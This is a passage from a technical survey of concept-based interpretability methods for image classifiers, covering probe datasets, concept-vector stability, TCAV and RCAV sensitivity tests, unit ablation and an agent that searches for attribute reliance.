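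Neuron 239 may respond to both, but Ramaswamy and colleagues think this is usually not the explanation, because the name from one collection mostly scored below the 0.04 cut-off in the other. That check is weak when a concept is rare. Intersection over union penalizes a concept for everything else the neuron marks, so a concept that hardly appears in a collection will score badly there even if the neuron responds to it. Dogs, for example, are in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

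Explanations of whole classes also changed with the probing dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues predicted the network's outputs from the labelled concepts in each image and looked at which concepts got the most weight. For "hockey arena", these were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

They then trained concept vectors for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the combined collections. The probes worked well, scoring an image with the concept higher than one without it 92% of the time on average for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

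Two concept detectors can agree on ordinary photographs even if their vectors are at right angles. Suppose two channels both rise from 0 to 4 whenever a box appears. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then detect boxes equally well. If repainting the box changes the activations from (4, 4) to (2, 4), the first detector's score halves and the second's stays the same. Researchers using different detectors would therefore disagree about whether the network's box detector is sensitive to colour, and the detectors' equal accuracy on ordinary photographs gives no reason to prefer either.

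Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probing images that resemble the network's training images. This is sensible but hard to do, because few image collections have concept labels. They tested each method on only one network, so the size of the effect may differ in other networks.

### Which part of the problem comes from the images

The ordinary probes on ResNet-50 did little better than guessing when random backgrounds replaced the original ones, but that test could not show whether the probing images or the network caused the problem. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) separated these causes in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*. They trained one set of detectors on ordinary photographs and another on the same objects pasted onto random scenes, then tested both sets on objects in new settings. If a weakness disappears after training on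 random scenes, it came from the probing images; otherwise, it may come from the network.

The detectors had one weight per channel and learned from pixel masks. Across seven networks, the detectors trained on ordinary photographs scored clearly higher on some backgrounds than on others. The average IoU for boats was 38% lower in engine rooms than on arbitrary backgrounds, and 21% higher on open land. Schwalbe and colleagues warn in particular about animals on roads, but the effects they measured there are small. Roads lowered the score by 0.9% for red foxes and 2.2% for African elephants, and raised it by 0.2% for cows. Engine rooms lowered the score for foxes by 15%, perhaps only because objects are hard to outline against pipes and machinery.

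Training the detectors on random scenes produced noticeably different concept vectors. The new detectors did better on unfamiliar backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original ones, so a good part of the original detectors' weakness there came from the probing images. One new background per training image was enough, so this precaution takes little extra work. These effects were similar in early, middle and late layers.

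### The number of images and the quality of the labels

The number of images a probe needs depends partly on what the researcher wants from it, and accuracy requires few. *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) trained five kinds of probe on eight networks and averaged each result over five repetitions with different images. Accuracy levelled off at around 200 images for concepts relevant to the network's task, and 250 images gave 97.3% of the best accuracy measured. Irrelevant concepts needed more images, and their probes were still much less accurate.

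Researchers often avoid training a probe on images that the network has already seen, in case the network's activations for them are unusual. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with traffic signs and drawings of trains. Even when all the images used to train the probe came from the network's training set, the probe's accuracy on new images did not fall significantly.

Wrong labels do more harm, especially when the mistakes follow a pattern. Flipping 20% of the labels at random reduced accuracy by 9.3% in relative terms. For CUB, the bird collection, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues checked 11 attributes by hand and found that 18.2% of the labels were wrong. Training on these labels reduced accuracy by 13.1%, although slightly fewer of them were wrong than in the random test. In 93.4% of the mistakes, the photograph was labelled with an attribute that was not visible. Because the researchers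 checked equal numbers of "present" and "absent" labels, about a third of the "present" labels must have been wrong.

As with the bottleneck models, such errors could make a "red throat" probe rely more on other features of the species, and so respond less to edits of the throat.

### Training the probe again

A probe can reach its best accuracy while its vector still changes from one training run to the next. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) measured this on three image classifiers and three object detectors. The researchers trained each probe 15 times under different starting conditions, using 80 images per concept, and calculated the average cosine similarity between the 15 vectors. Their stability score is this average multiplied by the probes' F1 score for telling the concept from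 the others.

The table shows the results for the last layer they tested in ResNet-50, with the concepts "stripes", "zigzags" and "dots".

| Weights in the probe | Similarity between runs | F1 score | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel and position | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| One per channel | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| One per position | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The usual kind of probe, in the first row, is very accurate, but two of its vectors are typically about 50° apart. Using one weight per channel makes the vectors much more alike and barely reduces accuracy. Similarity alone is a poor test, though, because the probes in the last row learn nearly the same vector every time, and that vector hardly detects the concept.

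Stability improved with more training images, but 80 were usually only slightly better than 40 or 60. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 per concept. More images may not remove all of the variation. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports a similar test on a text classifier, with a non-linear kind of concept detector. The variance of a score linking a concept to a class followed a/N + b, where N is the number of examples. In one layer, a was 0.235 and b was 0.0368, so at 100 examples about 94% of the variance came from b, which does not shrink as N grows. It is unclear whether image classifiers also have some variance that more examples cannot remove.

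Averaging several vectors is another way to get a stable one. If vectors of length 1 have an average similarity of c with each other, the average of N of them has a similarity of about

Nc / (1 + (N − 1)c)

with the average of another N. For c = 0.65 and N = 15, this is 0.97. But averaging removes only what varies between runs, so a bias common to all the probing images remains.

### One vector for several kinds of car

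A single vector can obscure differences within a concept, even if it is perfectly stable. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) describes a method that trains a separate vector for each image to distinguish the object from its background, then groups similar vectors. For "car", the groups corresponded to near, middle-distance and distant cars. The average of each group serves as a detector for that kind of car, and the average of all the vectors serves as a global detector.

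This is compatible with the earlier finding that a single detector can find body parts at very different sizes. Suppose two channels have activations of (3, 2) for near cars, (3, −2) for distant cars and (0, 0) for empty roads. The average over both kinds of car points along (1, 0), and a global detector with that vector gives 3 for every car, even though the second channel separates near cars from distant ones perfectly. A detector with a unit vector along (3, 2) gives about 3.6 for near cars and 1.4 for distant ones. The global detector's invariance to distance therefore doesn't show that the network is invariant to it.

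Some of the groups may reflect settings rather than cars, because each vector depends on the background in its own image. When Schwalbe and colleagues replaced the backgrounds, vectors from single images changed much more than global ones. Distant cars probably also have more road and sky around them than near cars. Pasting the same cars onto new scenes at several sizes and grouping the vectors again would help show which differences come from the cars.

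Averaged single-image vectors detect concepts at least as well as vectors trained on all the images at once. In late layers, the averaged vectors had a mean IoU of 0.48, compared with 0.45 for the others.

### Why two layers give different answers

Researchers often train a probe for the same concept in several layers and treat the resulting vectors as versions of one thing. Nicolson and colleagues show that the vectors generally can't have the same effect on the network. Let **a** be the activations in an earlier layer and f the calculation that turns them into the activations of a later one. Adding **u** in the earlier layer is equivalent to adding **v** in the later layer if

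f(**a** + **u**) = f(**a**) + **v** for every image.

If f only multiplies by weights and adds, such a **v** always exists. But most networks also apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The table shows what happens to one unit when **u** adds 2 to its value before the ReLU.

| Value before the ReLU | Output | Output after adding 2 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
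| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change usually depends on the image, so no fixed number added after the ReLU can match it. The exceptions are units that are positive for every image, both before and after the addition, and units that never become positive, but real units rarely behave in either way. The sigmoid has the same problem, because the effect of adding a fixed number to its input depends on the starting value.

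This proof rules out an exact match, but two vectors could still be close enough for practical purposes. Nicolson and colleagues therefore measured the length of the difference between the two sides of the equation, using the concept "striped" in ResNet-50. This error stayed above zero even for a later-layer vector that they had optimised to reduce it. Ordinary concept vectors had larger errors than the optimised vector but smaller errors than random vectors. So the vectors in different layers are related but not interchangeable, and Nicolson and colleagues speculate that these vectors capture different components of the same concept.

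A class's sensitivity to a concept can differ between layers. In a network trained on simple drawings, the vector for "cross" raised a class score in one layer and lowered it in the next, although the probes in both layers were over 93% accurate. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer and to have no effect in earlier ones.

Sensitivity to an attribute can differ between layers. For example, repainting a car may change a unit's value before the ReLU but not after it. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers.

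### Tracing a concept to the network's own training images

A concept might also depend heavily on a few of the network's own training images. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* with two concepts, "snake" and the boundary between fine detail and a smooth area. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18 on a tenth of ImageNet, each from a different random start, and trained probes on each copy. Their first probes used images from Broden and worked poorly on ImageNet photographs, another sign of how much the probing images matter, so they replaced the Broden images with images from ImageNet.

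They then used a method called TRAK to estimate how much each of the network's training images had influenced the probe's answers. For "snake", the most influential images in an early layer had snake-like textures, while those in deeper layers showed whole snakes. They removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential images, retrained the networks from scratch, and trained new probes on the original probing images. Probe accuracy did not change for either concept, even when they removed 10,000 images, about 8% of the training set.

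Konz and colleagues conclude that the networks learn a concept from many images rather than a few special ones. For "snake" this is fairly convincing, though the training set contained only about 2,190 snake photographs, so most of the 10,000 removed images must have shown something else. The evidence for the other concept is weak, because its test set had only 20 images and accuracy could change only in steps of five percentage points. The influence scores were also similar for most images, so removing the highest-scoring ones was unlikely to make much difference. They measured only accuracy, and a snake probe could remain just as accurate after the retraining but respond quite differently to a snake of another colour.

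The study also shows how to compare detectors from separately trained networks. Two networks may hold the same information in differently arranged channels, which makes their concept vectors look unrelated. If a rotation U relates both the activations and the concept vectors, so that **z**₁ = U**z**₂ and **v**₁ = U**v**₂, then the scores are equal, **v**₁ · **z**₁ = **v**₂ · **z**₂, because rotating both vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged. To check whether attribute sensitivity survives retraining, a researcher should therefore run both networks on the same edited images and compare the changes in score.

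### What a measurement should come with

"The car detector is sensitive to colour" is too little information for anyone to repeat the test or judge how far the result extends. A usable report, with invented numbers, might read as follows:

Repainting 200 red cars grey lowered the car probes' scores by 0.8 standard deviations of their values on ordinary photographs. The average fall ranged from 0.6 to 1.0 across 15 probes, each trained on a new random selection of 60 street photographs with cars and 60 without. The probes were logistic regressions with one weight per channel, applied to the output of the last block of ResNet-50 after the ReLU. Repainting red cars red lowered the scores by 0.1, and the scores of probes trained on images with no common concept changed by 0.2 on average.

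The report has to say what the researcher repeated. Training the detector 15 times on the same photographs shows how much the starting weights matter. Selecting new photographs each time also shows how much the choice of images matters. Only retraining the network shows whether another network of the same design would behave the same way. None of these would reveal a problem common to all street photographs, so the researcher also needs a second source of images, such as cars in showrooms. If the showroom probes gave a fall of 0.7, the sensitivity to colour would look like a property of the network. If they gave 0.1, the researcher would have two different detectors with the same label, and should report both figures rather than their average.

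## Does the class score change when a detector's response changes?

A probe can read a concept accurately from a layer even if the prediction doesn't depend on that concept. Suppose one activation in a layer rises with the number of wheels in the picture, another rises with the amount of red, and the score for "bicycle" is twice the first activation. A probe can read the amount of red perfectly from the second activation, but changing that activation never affects the bicycle score. The network may still use it to score "fire engine", since all the class scores depend on the same layer, or it may not use it at all, because training doesn't necessarily remove harmless information.

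Researchers test whether a class score depends on a concept by moving the activations along the concept's vector or by removing the units that represent it.

### The slope of a class score

Let h(**z**) be the score that the rest of the network calculates for a class from a layer's activations **z**. Moving the activations a small distance ε along the concept vector **v** adds εvᵢ to activation i. The partial derivative ∂h/∂zᵢ is the rate at which the score changes with that activation, so the total change is about

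ε Σᵢ (∂h/∂zᵢ) vᵢ

Dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives the directional derivative, which is the slope of the class score along the concept vector:

S = ∇h(**z**) · **v**

This is the class sensitivity for one image. Kim and colleagues calculate it for every image of a class and report the share of images for which it is positive. They call the method TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors":

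TCAV score = (images of the class with S > 0) / (all images of the class)

In an invented example, the score for "sports car" is 5 × max(0, z₁ − 2) − z₂, and the vector for "red" is (0.6, 0.8). The first activation, z₁, affects the score only when it is above 2.

| Image | Activations | Gradient of the score | Slope S along "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car | (3, 1) | (5, −1) | 5 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 2.2 |
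| Second car | (1.9, 1) | (0, −1) | −0.8 |
| Third car | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −0.8 |

The slope is positive for one image of the three, so the TCAV score is 1/3.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could test in another way. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. The word always matched the picture for one network and was sometimes random for the others. When they tested the networks on pictures without words, the networks still recognised cabs, so they must have relied mainly on the picture. The TCAV scores for the picture were also high. For cucumbers, accuracy without the word and the TCAV score for the picture both rose as the words in the training set became less reliable.

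TCAV can also help explain errors. A network for grading diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade. A doctor who saw this result wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight.

### Comparison with random vectors

A vector trained on meaningless images also gets a TCAV score. Reversing a vector reverses the sign of every slope, so random directions have an average score of 0.5, but any one of them can score far from that. If the rest of the network is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, and every vector with a nonzero slope scores exactly 0 or 1. A score of 1 in a layer close to the output is therefore weak evidence that the concept matters.

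To exclude meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the probe about 500 times, each time with new random negative images. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test eliminated a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra".

With 500 runs, the t-test can detect very small differences. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009. The average is then more than three standard errors from 0.5, even though a single random vector could easily score 0.53.

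In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) propose a stricter comparison, the permutation test. They shuffle the labels of the concept images, train a new vector on the shuffled labels, and repeat this up to 500 times. The real vector passes if few of the shuffled ones have a score as far from 0.5 as its own.

They tried both tests on textures for the class "great white shark", where they expected no effect. Every TCAV result was significant under the t-test, and 60% were under the permutation test. These figures seem to come from only 15 results (three textures in five layers), and nobody knows for certain that texture has no effect on how the network recognises sharks. Even so, researchers can't use a test that finds an effect every time to decide which concepts matter.

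### A dog vector and 1,000 classes

In 2025, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the slope to check whether a vector labelled "dog" has the effect its name implies. ResNet-50 sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, 117 of which are dog breeds, so moving the activations towards "dog" should favour those breeds. They measured how often a tiny step along the vector raised the predicted probability of each class. They used photographs of dogs for all 1,000 classes, whereas Kim and colleagues used photographs of the class in question.

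The step raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time. For most other classes the share was close to 50%, as expected for an irrelevant concept. All probe types gave similar patterns. The share was also above 50% for some related classes, such as primates, though less so when the probes had one weight per channel.

A perfect "dog" vector might not reach 100% on this test, because the class probabilities add up to 1. In a photograph of a beagle, a general push towards "dog" could raise the probability of "beagle" and lower that of "poodle". The result is good evidence that the later layers treat the vector as related to dogs, but weaker evidence that the vector represents only dogs. A vector that also contained "fur" could produce much the same pattern, including the rise for primates.

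In several late layers, the dog breeds did not stand out at all. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues think that the vectors in those layers represent the concept poorly, even though probes usually become more accurate in later layers. A network with 117 dog breeds among its classes very likely uses the concept "dog", so a missing effect in one layer is poor evidence that the prediction ignores a concept.

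### Larger steps

A slope describes only very small changes. In the sports-car example, the second car has a slope of −0.8, but a step of length 1 along "red" moves its activations from (1.9, 1) to (2.5, 1.8). This takes the first activation past 2, and the score rises from −1 to 0.7. The TCAV score also doesn't reflect the size of each slope. The three slopes average +0.2, but a reader might conclude from a TCAV score of 1/3 that red usually counts against "sports car".

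Pfau and colleagues address both problems with a method called RCAV (robust concept activation vectors). They take a step of a fixed length α, usually 10, and record the change in the predicted probability p of the class:

s = p(**z** + α**v**) − p(**z**)

This gives a size for each image, but RCAV's score for a whole class is the share of images with s ≥ 0, minus 0.5, so it discards size just as TCAV does. With RCAV and the permutation test, 13% of the shark tests showed a significant effect, and none did after correction for the number of tests.

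To test whether s predicts the effect of a real change in the image, they trained a network on photographs of lymph-node tissue in which the cancerous tissue had extra contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured the change in the network's prediction. The table shows how often each method picked the more contrast-sensitive image of a pair, where guessing would score 50%.

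| Layer, from early to late | RCAV | TCAV slope |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% |

TCAV does no better than chance for individual images only in the earliest layer in the table, although Pfau and colleagues draw that conclusion about TCAV in general. They explain it by saying that a slope can't describe curved responses, but their own results cast doubt on that explanation. In the earliest layer, a step of 0.1 still ordered 81% of pairs correctly. The average change in probability also grew in proportion to the step, from 0.00002 at a step of 0.1 to 0.002 at a step of 10, as it would if the slope were accurate.

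Part of RCAV's advantage may instead come from using probabilities. When a network is almost certain of a class, the probability of that class hardly changes when the image changes. This effect influences both RCAV and the contrast test, but not the slope of a raw class score.

RCAV did less well on pictures of clothing with altered textures, where it ordered 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 53% for TCAV. Changing the texture moved the activations in different directions for different images, so no single vector could describe the change well, and a longer step can't fix this.

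In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) used RCAV on a network that distinguishes real faces from manipulated ones. They found 16 concept directions in one of its late layers. One direction matched hair, with an intersection over union of 0.30, but had a negligible effect on the network's answer. Three others also had little effect. These look like concepts that can be read from the layer but that the network doesn't use. But an RCAV score near zero can also mean that a direction raises the probability for half the images and lowers it for the other half, so the average size of the change is worth reporting too.

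### Credit for another concept's effect

Neither method can correct for entanglement, which is probably why the "red" vector raised the score for "striped triangles" in the simple drawings. The slope along a sum of vectors is the sum of the slopes, so if

**v** = 0.8 **r** + 0.6 **t**,

where **r** is pure "red" and **t** is pure "triangle", then

S(**v**) = 0.8 S(**r**) + 0.6 S(**t**).

If the class score has a slope of 0 along **r** and 5 along **t**, its slope along the vector labelled "red" is 3, entirely due to triangles. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking the vectors of related concepts for such overlaps before interpreting the scores. A researcher should also calculate the slope along the encoding direction, not the decoding direction.

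### Do the concepts add up to the prediction?

A list of concepts that each affect a class score may still explain little of it. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference, test whether an explanation can reproduce the network's output. They study methods that find concepts without labels and give each concept an importance for each class. Their measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's response by its importance and adds up the results:

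predicted score for class i = Σₖ (importance of concept k for class i) × (response of concept k)

They compare these predictions with the network's real scores for all classes. They also convert both sets of scores to probabilities and calculate how much probability would have to move between classes for the two to match. This amount is 0 for a perfect explanation and 1 for the worst possible one.

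To check SURF, researchers took a perfect explanation from the weights of the network's last layer and replaced its importances with random numbers. An older measure still gave the explanation a perfect score because it doesn't use the importances. The SURF distance rose from 0 to 0.86. The random explanation still picked the same top class as the network 97.5% of the time, so agreement on the top class is a poor test of an explanation.

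Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven existing methods on a ResNet-50 that recognises about 100 kinds of object, allowing five concepts per class. The best was a sparse autoencoder, with a distance of 0.195, so about a fifth of the probability was on the wrong classes. Another method, CRAFT, picked the network's top class 91% of the time but had a distance of 0.88. With more concepts, several methods barely improved or got worse.

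SURF works only on the last layer, where the class scores are weighted sums of the activations. It also can't evaluate a TCAV score, which is a share of images, not an amount that can be added to a prediction. TCAV may correctly show that stripes raise the score for "zebra" without showing how much of that score comes from stripes.

### Removing the units for an attribute

Removal tests whether a network can do without a signal. Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem (2015), in *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks*, applied it to attributes such as "furry", "metallic" and "red". They ran 9,600 photographs labelled with 25 attributes through AlexNet and recorded about 660,000 activations for each. For each attribute, they then looked for weights **w** that predict the label from the activations **x**:

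minimise Σ (**w** · **x** − label)², subject to Σᵢ |wᵢ| ≤ μ

A small μ forces most weights to zero, and the positions that keep a non-zero weight are the "attribute-centric nodes". In a convolutional layer, a node is one cell of a feature map, not a whole channel. On new photographs, the nodes ranked an image with the attribute above one without it 89% of the time on average.

Escorcia and colleagues then set the nodes for all 25 attributes to zero and tested AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen nodes from each layer. Both removals reduced accuracy, but removing the attribute nodes reduced it more, in some cases by over 20 percentage points.

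They also removed the nodes for smaller groups of attributes. The table shows the change in average precision for some of the classes this affected most and least. Average precision measures recognition on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attributes whose nodes they removed | Most affected | Least affected |
|---|---|---|
| Black, brown, furry | Indri, a lemur (−0.50); Chesapeake Bay retriever (−0.38); gazelle (−0.33) | Bathtub (+0.04); chain (+0.05) |
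| Green, red, orange, yellow | Butternut squash (−0.50); pomegranate (−0.42); banana (−0.31) | Sports car (+0.05); American chameleon (+0.05) |
| Grey, metallic, shiny | Crane (−0.63); police van (−0.58); pickup (−0.50) | Hamster (−0.03); weasel (−0.03) |

The pattern mostly makes sense, though the American chameleon is usually green and yet was slightly easier to recognise without the nodes for green.

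The comparison with random nodes is less convincing than the differences between classes. Many nodes in AlexNet output zero for most images, so removing random nodes may have little effect. Nodes that predict an attribute must be active for some images, and removing active nodes could have a larger effect whatever they represent. A stronger control would select nodes in the same way after shuffling the attribute labels.

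That objection doesn't explain why removing the "metallic" nodes makes the network worse at recognising police vans but not hamsters. But a node that helps predict "metallic" may respond to vehicles rather than metal. The search for nodes included AlexNet's output layer, which has one unit per class. If the removals included that layer too, part of the result would be automatic, because the "police van" unit is a good predictor of "metallic" and the network can't recognise police vans without it.

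Setting a unit to zero also has side effects. Kumar and Ahuja object that zero may not mean "concept absent", and that the altered activations may be unlike any a real image produces. The choice of value affects the result. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, fixing feature maps at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, perhaps because zero is a common output in these networks.

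### Do highly selective units matter?

The same 2018 paper tests whether the units that respond most selectively to one class are also the most important. It compares each unit's class selectivity with how much the network's error on test images grows when that unit alone is removed.

In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing highly selective feature maps did no more damage than removing others.

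A unit can be selective for a concept without being selective for a class. A curve detector responds to clocks, cups and wheels, so its class selectivity is low, but the network may need it to recognize many classes. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a study by Ukita (2018) in which removing units with strong orientation preferences did more damage than removing units with weak ones. The 2018 results on class selectivity therefore do not show that selective concept detectors are unimportant.

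Average accuracy can also hide a large loss in one class. If removing a unit lowers the accuracy for "bus" from 80% to 30% in a network with 1,000 equally common classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Leavitt and Morcos describe a reply by Zhou and colleagues (2018), who found that removing class-selective units did reduce accuracy for particular classes, though gains in other classes often cancelled the loss. The class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit was selective for, so a unit's name does not reliably predict the effect of removing it.

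Removing single units can also mislead because units can be redundant. Suppose two units each output 4 for a wheel, and the network recognises a car if their sum is at least 3. Removing either unit changes no predictions, but removing both stops the network from recognising any cars. Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed the original result for single units, but when they removed units cumulatively, selectivity appeared beneficial.

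Leavitt and Morcos avoided removal altogether by changing how much selectivity a network learns. They added a term to the training loss:

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them. Penalising selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on a reduced version of ImageNet by more than 2%. A ResNet-20 trained on small photographs lost no accuracy when its average selectivity was cut by a factor of 2.5, and about 2% when it was cut by a factor of about 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. Penalising selectivity in single units also mostly reduced it in combinations of units, which suggests that the networks had not simply moved it there.

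These networks can classify images well with very little class selectivity in their hidden units. An ordinary network may still depend on the selective units that it happened to learn. Testing this would require removing all the units for a concept together, comparing the damage with that from removing other equally active units, and reporting accuracy for each class separately.

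## Which object attributes do a classifier's predictions rely on?

As with the repainted car, a researcher can measure reliance on an attribute by changing it and recording the class score, without looking inside the network. Choosing which attributes to change is harder. A car can vary in colour, size, viewpoint and surroundings, and if the score depends on the street, a researcher who tests only colour will not find out.

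### An agent that searches for attributes

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, from October 2025, gives this search to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The resulting system, SAIA, takes a vision model and a target such as "suit". It writes short programs that can get the model's score for any image, fetch the highest-scoring photographs from a collection, generate or edit pictures, and describe what several pictures have in common. A run has five steps:

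1. SAIA lists attributes that might raise the score, based partly on the highest-scoring photographs.
2. It tests them by generating and editing pictures, for example by changing the colour of a suit, and reading the scores.
3. It states a conclusion, such as "the model favours suits in corporate settings".
4. A separate copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten of pictures that should score low. All 20 include a suit.
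5. An image generator makes the pictures, and the vision model scores them. If the two groups' average scores are far enough apart, the run ends. Otherwise SAIA gets the pictures and scores, revises its conclusion and starts again.

Most runs end after two to four rounds, and the limit is ten. SAIA used the last step to correct its mistake about teddy bears in educational settings.

Earlier agents had no such check. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of artificial functions for testing methods that describe parts of a network. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the paper's own agent failed to describe nearly half of these functions and missed finer details. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which can generate and edit images and run repeated experiments. MAIA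 uses much the same tools as SAIA but stops at its first conclusion.

### Models with planted dependencies

To find out how often SAIA is right, the researchers needed models whose dependencies they already knew. They built 130 of them, each from two existing models. In a "bus" model that depends on red, for instance, an object detector gives the picture a score s for "bus", and a second model checks whether the bus is red. The final score is

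- a low random number if the detector finds no bus,
- s if it finds a red bus, and
- (1 − α)s if it finds a bus of another colour.

With s = 0.8, a green bus gets 0.4 when α is 0.5 and only 0.08 when α is 0.9. (The paper describes the discount as multiplying the score by α, but it also treats a higher α as a stronger dependence, which fits only if the multiplier is 1 − α.)

The 18 kinds of dependence cover five colours, two materials, six settings, the object's state (such as a vase with flowers in it), and four categories based on the gender or age of a person with the object. Some models reverse a stereotype, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly when the person is a woman, so the benchmark can check that SAIA doesn't just report familiar biases. Only 31 of the models depend on colour or material, so the benchmark mostly tests whether SAIA can find dependencies on an object's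 surroundings.

The main measure is how well a conclusion predicts which of 20 new pictures will score high and which low. SAIA's conclusions improved over successive rounds, and by the end they were more accurate than those from a MAIA-style agent and from the best of ten MAIA-style runs. They were less accurate for the reversed stereotypes.

The improvement looks smaller when the conclusions are compared with the planted attribute itself. For strong dependencies, a language model judged SAIA's conclusion closer to the truth than a competitor's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

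The researchers also built ten models with two planted attributes each. In the five models where a high score required both attributes, SAIA found both in four. In the five where either attribute was enough, it found both in one and neither in three. One detector gave higher scores to benches that were wooden or on a beach, but SAIA described it as favouring "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". The mistake is reasonable, since such benches are usually wooden, but it would mislead anyone predicting the detector's score for a metal bench in a park.

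### Teachers and pedestrians

The researchers then applied SAIA to two widely used models. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a phrase such as "A picture of a teacher", and YOLOv8 locates objects in street scenes. The table shows the average scores for pictures with and without the attribute SAIA found.

| Model and target | Attribute | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
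|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45° | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

The difference has the same direction in real photographs every time, so what SAIA found is not just a quirk of the image generator. The size of the difference is less reliable. In real photographs, it shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and doubles from 0.21 to 0.42 for pedestrians. Pedestrians away from crosswalks may also be further from the camera or partly hidden behind parked cars, which would lower their scores. Comparing scores for the same pedestrian before and after editing out the crosswalk would give a better estimate of the crosswalk's effect.

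Some of this reliance is reasonable. "Teacher" is a role, and an adult in a classroom is more likely to be a teacher than the same adult in a park. But a person crossing the road is a pedestrian wherever they cross, and a driving system particularly needs to detect people who cross where there is no crosswalk.

### Planted and learned dependencies

A planted dependency is probably simpler than most learned ones. It involves one named attribute, and the discount is the same whenever that attribute is missing. A trained classifier may depend a little on each of several attributes, or on a pattern that has no name. SAIA's difficulty with two alternative attributes suggests that its benchmark results overstate how well it would do on such a classifier.

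The planted models also give a low score whenever the object is absent, so the attribute alone can never cause a false detection, as it might in a trained classifier. *DiG-IN* (2023) examines a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab" by editing photographs to change its activation. Edits that raised the activation added sand to the background, and edits that lowered it removed the sand. Edits for a "prairie chicken" neuron added and removed dry grass in the same way. Showing the classifier sand with no crab would test whether sand alone causes a false detection. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a test set for this purpose, Spurious ImageNet, whose images contain only the misleading features for 100 ImageNet classes. SAIA's final check could miss such false detections because all 20 of its pictures contain the target.

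Errors on ordinary test photographs may not reveal that a classifier depends on a particular feature. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) points out that a network could use a misleading feature and still classify every image correctly, for example if it relied on sand to recognize fiddler crabs and every fiddler crab in the test set was on sand. The study therefore examines the five internal features that matter most to each class, rather than errors.

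The image generator can add biases of its own. Asked for "a person wearing a tie", it nearly always drew a man. To test how much this matters, the researchers used a tie detector that responded more strongly to ties worn by men, and controlled how often the generator drew men and women. SAIA found the detector's dependence on gender every time, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men, presumably because it had few women to compare them with. In another test, the researchers replaced half of SAIA's picture requests with blank ones, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. These results are encouraging, but the researchers introduced the biases and failures on purpose. They provide less evidence about whether SAIA would detect a subtle bias that nobody thought to test, such as a generator that always draws metal benches in cities.

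### Setting texture against shape

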